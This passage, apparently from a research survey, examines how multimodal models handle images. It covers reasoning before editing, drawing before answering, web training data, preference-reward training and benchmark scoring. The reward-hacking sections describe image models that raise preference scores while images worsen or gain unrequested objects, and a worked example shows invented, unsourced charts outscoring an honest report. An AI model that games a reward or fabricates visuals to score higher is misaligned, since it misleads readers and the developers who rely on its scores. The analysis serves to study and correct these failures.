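Written reasoning can also make images worse. *MMaDA-Parallel* (2025) introduced ParaBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts (200 for editing and 100 for new images) that scores both the written reasoning and the picture. The paper tested Bagel with and without reasoning and found that reasoning could lower the quality of Bagel's edits. It concluded that poor reasoning misleads the image generator, and proposed a model that produces text and image in parallel, so that the image doesn't depend on finished reasoning.

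These results needn't conflict. Suppose a model draws the crab correctly with probability $d$ when it doesn't reason first. With reasoning, it states the fact correctly with probability $r$ and then follows that statement with probability $f$. If wrong reasoning always leads to a wrong picture, reasoning helps only when

$$r f > d$$

With $d = 0.3$ and $f = 0.7$, the reasoning has to be right more than 43% of the time. It probably would be for a well-known fact about crabs, but it might not be for an edit that involves several objects and positions, and the mistake would then appear in the picture.

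The comparison on ParaBench shows that turning on reasoning can make results worse, but the explanation that errors pass from text to image is still an inference. Researchers could test it by correcting the faulty reasoning by hand and regenerating the image with everything else unchanged.

### Drawing before answering

So far, having a model sketch a diagram before it reaches a conclusion usually makes its answers worse. The reason to try it, including in systems that write reports, is that people often sketch diagrams to solve problems. If reasoning in words can help a model draw, drawing might also help it reason.

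In the full experiment by Yu and colleagues, 13 combinations of vision-language model and image generator answered questions in ten tasks, with and without a generated image. Adding the image lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points overall, with declines in 106 of the 130 comparisons. The average loss on VSTAR was 21 points. In one example, the question was about a small blue stool, but the generated image showed a plausible-looking large white one, which the model used as evidence.

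The problem also affected stronger models. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best accuracy without generated images on eight of the ten tasks, but lost an average of 6.9 points when it used Google's Nano Banana to draw. The unified models Bagel and Janus-Pro each did worse on eight tasks. Asking Qwen3-VL 8B to reason longer didn't remove the loss on any of the three benchmarks where the researchers tried this.

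Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, found the same general pattern with more than 30 models and about 3,000 questions. Unified models usually did worse than the vision-language models they were built on, even without drawing anything. Generating an image first typically lowered accuracy further, though some tasks involving space, visual illusions or several rounds of reasoning showed consistent gains.

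The exceptions suggest when a drawing is useful. In the study by Yu and colleagues, generated images helped in 12 of 13 combinations, by up to 23.8 points, when the question was whether an object would fit in a particular place. This is probably because the drawing shows a situation that doesn't exist in the original photograph. For questions from the same benchmark about the scene as it was, accuracy fell in 12 of the 13 combinations. But when the researchers held the hint fixed for the "would it fit" questions, the generated image made no clear difference (a gain of 1.9 points, with an interval from −5.7 to +8.6). Some of the original gain may therefore have come from writing the hint.

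Correct pictures can help slightly. On maze questions, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 44.7% without an extra image, 49.8% with a correct reference image and 40.0% with a generated one. When it could choose whether to generate an image, it did so for only 2–12% of questions, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the score without images.

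## How training and scoring reward plausible visuals

Systems often draw a visual when they lack the facts for it, instead of leaving it out. Possible causes are the documents a model learns from, the scores its developers train it to raise, and requests and benchmarks that call for visuals even when there is nothing to show. The evidence is strongest for the scores, although nearly all of it concerns stand-alone pictures, not charts in reports.

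### Learning from web pages

Unified models learn where pictures belong partly from web pages, where images are often only loosely related to the text. *Multimodal C4* (2023) presents MMC4, a collection of more than 100 million web documents in which an algorithm placed each image beside a sentence with a similar CLIP vector. This method could easily put the wind-farm picture beside the sentence about wind's 40% share, because both are about wind power. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to put stock photographs beside statistics.

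*CoMM* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate how well images matched text in 5,000 documents from each of two large collections. MMC4 scored 4.66, apparently out of 10, and OBELICS, which tries to preserve the structure of the original pages, scored 3.81. The ratings depend heavily on the judge, since Llama 3 rated MMC4 at 6.53. *OBELICS* (2023) reports that only 60.6% of MMC4's images are unique, compared with 84.3% in the OBELICS collection, and that MMC4 documents with many images often have little text. Both papers were promoting a rival to MMC4. Their figures suggest that loose matches are common, but don't show how many images are decorative or unsupported.

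#### What cleaner data changed

*A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* also introduced InterSyn, a dataset of 1.8 million illustrated answers that AI models wrote and then corrected. Each sample goes through three loops:

1. A language model writes a question on a set topic and revises it after comments from an evaluator.
2. The model writes an answer and a caption for the picture, and revises both in the same way.
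3. An image generator draws the caption. A vision-language model compares the picture with the question and answer, and its comments lead to a new caption and a new picture.

Each loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the evaluator has no suggestions. People rated the answers to 7,000 questions after different numbers of rounds, on SynJudge's scale from 0 to 5:

| Answer rounds | Image rounds | Image completeness | Image quality | Synergy |
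|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.01 | 4.42 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.11 | 4.37 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.53 |

Synergy rose by 0.73 points over three rounds while image quality hardly changed, so the loop improved what the pictures showed. The first redrawing helped most, and rounds four and five added almost nothing.

The researchers then fine-tuned four models on random samples of InterSyn. The table shows their synergy scores from SynJudge:

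| Model | Before | 25,000 samples | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anole | 2.26 | 2.40 | 2.74 | 2.87 | 3.11 |
| VILA-U | 2.19 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.47 |
| VARGPT-v1.1 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.53 |
| Bagel | 2.87 | 3.28 | 3.56 | 3.78 | 4.02 |

All four models had made more than half of their total gain by 50,000 samples. Bagel's image quality score barely changed (4.23 before and 4.25 after), so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the improvement. Bagel also became slightly worse at image understanding, losing about two points on each of two tests after training on 50,000 samples.

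It is less clear that the quality of the data caused these gains, because the researchers didn't train the same models on an equal amount of web data or on InterSyn samples from before the refinement. Some of the gain may come from learning the format. VARGPT-v1.1's image completeness rose from 1.01 to 2.45 with the first 25,000 samples, which suggests that it was learning simply to include a suitable picture. The same team built both the dataset and the judge.

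The loop also doesn't check anything against outside evidence. If an answer contains an invented seasonal pattern in wind power, the vision-language model's feedback will lead to revisions until the picture shows that pattern. InterSyn is therefore fairly good evidence that cleaner data improves agreement between images and text, but it does not show whether cleaner data makes images better supported by evidence.

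Xing and colleagues attribute misaligned output to a shortage of good interleaved data, but their model, Wan-Weaver, did well without any real interleaved documents. They trained its planning component on synthetic articles that had detailed captions in place of images. The planner learned from these when to switch from text to a picture and what the picture should show. A model can therefore learn this without web pages, but it may pick up the habits of the language models that wrote the articles.

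### Training against a score

After its initial training, an image model often goes through further training to raise a score, called the *reward*. The reward usually comes from a second model that has learned to predict which of two images people will prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, each image gets a number $r$, and

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Congruency Score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained such a model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. They then repeated this loop up to 150 times:

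1. The image model draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts.
2. The reward model scores every image.
3. Each image gets a weight based on how its score $R_i$ compares with the average $\bar{R}$ for its prompt, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the batch:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{5s},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

4. The image model changes slightly, so that images with weights above one half become more likely and the others less likely.

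"Clip" keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. An image one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.6.

The model's images are compared only with each other. If all 24 pictures of a male fiddler crab wrongly show matching claws, the one with the highest score still gets the largest weight, and the model learns to draw more crabs like it. The voters could have noticed the error, but the process didn't require them to know what a fiddler crab looks like.

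#### When the score rises and the images get worse

Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt specified only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A model trained to raise a preference score called HPSv3 added a person, and the image still scored highly.

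Ban and colleagues measured the effect on two strong image models, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. When they trained FLUX.2 on preference alone, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. The table shows how often a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's image to the original model's:

| Reward | FLUX.2 | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
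| Preference and a question list | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| The same, with a penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 55.3% |

These figures make the training look more effective than it was, because the researchers saved five versions during each run and reported the best one. Even so, preference training alone barely changed FLUX.2's results and made Ideogram 4's much worse.

Scores for text agreement have the same problem. FLUX.2 won only 36.6% of comparisons after training on a question list alone, and 29.0% after training with a 2025 recipe that combined preference scores with CLIPScore, GenEval and a test of lettering. Combining preference scores with a question list led the model to add extra objects. When a prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model added a solid wooden horse. Ban and colleagues suggest that it inserts extra objects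 to make the requested ones easier to recognize.

A win rate combines accuracy with looks, but *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately for two sizes of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o judged the images on WISE, the benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge. Consistency here means how well an image matches its prompt.

| Model and training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
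|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger model, preference reward | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Larger model, preference and object detection | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Smaller model, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller model, preference reward | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The preference reward made the larger model's images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less accurate. The smaller model improved on all three scores, perhaps because it had much room to improve. Adding a reward for objects that a detector could find improved all three scores for the larger model too. Reward hacking therefore isn't inevitable, though Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colours and distorted objects with the combined reward.

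They also tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. The preference model scored the image without the defect higher in only 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Using its scores as a training reward therefore does little to discourage such defects.

Together, these studies give good evidence that an image model can raise its score without becoming more accurate. They are not fully independent, because Cho-Jui Hsieh co-authored both main studies and *AutoRubric-T2I*. None tested whether a picture's claims had a source. The results don't apply directly to charts that an agent draws with code, unless developers train the agent against a similar score.

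#### Vetoes instead of bonuses

Ban and colleagues also tested two ways to use detectors for known faults, such as garbled lettering. One gave the model a bonus for each image without the fault. The other cancelled any positive preference reward when the detector found the fault, and added no reward for avoiding it. FLUX.2 won 52.6% of comparisons with the bonus and 63.5% with the cancellation, probably because a bonus gives the model one more score to exploit.

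A similar veto for charts would cancel the credit for attractive design when an audit finds an invented value. Citing a source would not earn a bonus by itself.

### Image quotas and points for presence

Many requests specify how many images to include. If a user asks for a report with five charts and the data support only two, the system has to produce fewer charts than requested, split the data into trivial charts or invent something. Benchmarks such as WeaverBench and FactVerse check the count, and the UniWeaver benchmark requires exactly one image per passage.

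TVIR-Bench scores variety by counting chart types, though it sets no fixed quota. On a topic that relies on data, a report with four types of chart must get 9 or 10 out of 10 for variety, and a report with one type gets 3 or 4. The judge may not adjust these ranges for quality and must give no credit on a checklist item when the report says that no data was found.

#### A small example

Suppose two systems write the same text about wind power, worth 70 out of 100, and no monthly figures exist. One adds no visual. The other adds the invented monthly chart without a source. TVIR-Bench averages five visual scores, which might look like this:

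| Visual score | No chart | Invented chart |
|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0 | 90 |
| Layout, number and variety | 0 | 50 |
| Caption | 0 | 80 |
| Fit with the text | 0 | 70 |
| Consistency with sources | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 58 |

The overall score is the mean of the text and visual scores, so the report without a chart gets 35 and the report with the invented chart gets 64. If the invented chart cites the grid company's annual report, which has no monthly figures to contradict it, the chart's consistency score can rise to 100 and the report's overall score to 74. Spreading the invented values over four types of chart could add about three more points.

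Two changes to the scoring rules could reverse the order. If the evidence can't support a visual, a report without one could be scored on its text alone. The rules could also deduct points for each plotted value that no source contains. In this example, deducting 5 points per value would take off 60 points for the twelve bars.

| Rule | No chart | Invented chart, no source | Invented chart, cites the annual report |
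|---|---|---|---|
| Current scoring | 35 | 64 | 74 |
| Option to omit | 70 | 64 | 74 |
| Penalty | 35 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 70 | 4 | 14 |

With the option to omit, the honest report scores higher than the unsourced chart, but not higher than the chart with a misleading citation. With the penalty, it scores higher than both, and any penalty above 3.25 points per value would be enough. But the penalty would sometimes lower the score for true values that the auditor failed to find, and the option to omit could lead a system to skip charts that are hard to make. Someone would have to decide for each task whether a supported visual was possible.

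Ma and colleagues checked that the data for visuals existed for their benchmark, so a zero for leaving out every visual is reasonable there. The same scoring would be a poor guide on open-ended topics, where nobody has checked whether the data exist.

#### Do these rules change what systems draw?

The public scoring rules reward systems for including charts. When Ma and colleagues removed the chart-drawing component from their agent, its overall score on 20 tasks fell from 73.9 to 63.8, mostly because its visual scores dropped. Yue and colleagues simulated a perfect filter, which also lowered the judge's rating of visual integration. A developer optimizing for either score would have a reason to keep the charts.

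There is much less evidence that such scores or quotas cause systems to invent visuals. Researchers could test this by giving one system the same topics with and without a required number of charts, then checking every plotted value.

### The case for decorative pictures

Many readers want illustrations, even ones that don't prove anything. A photograph can set a mood, break up a long page or show what a wind farm looks like.

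Work by Ban and colleagues gives this view some support. They penalized unrequested additions only for prompts that a language model had classified as strict, such as a request for a spaceship with no background. About a quarter of the 10,000 training prompts were open, such as "cat in red moccasins", and the researchers regard extra details there as a legitimate creative choice. When they applied the penalty to every prompt, the judge model preferred FLUX.2's images less often, and the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. But people had requested these pictures for their own sake, and a reader of a market report may want something different.

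Whether a decorative picture does harm depends on what it leads readers to believe. A drawing of a dragon in a children's story doesn't mislead anyone. The wind-farm picture contains almost no factual claims, but such pictures can make a nearby claim seem truer. It also takes up space that a useful chart could fill, and it becomes a problem if a benchmark counts it as evidence.

A scoring system could allow for this by giving a purely decorative picture no points and no penalty. The wind-farm picture could then stay in the report, as long as its caption doesn't name a wind farm that the picture doesn't show.
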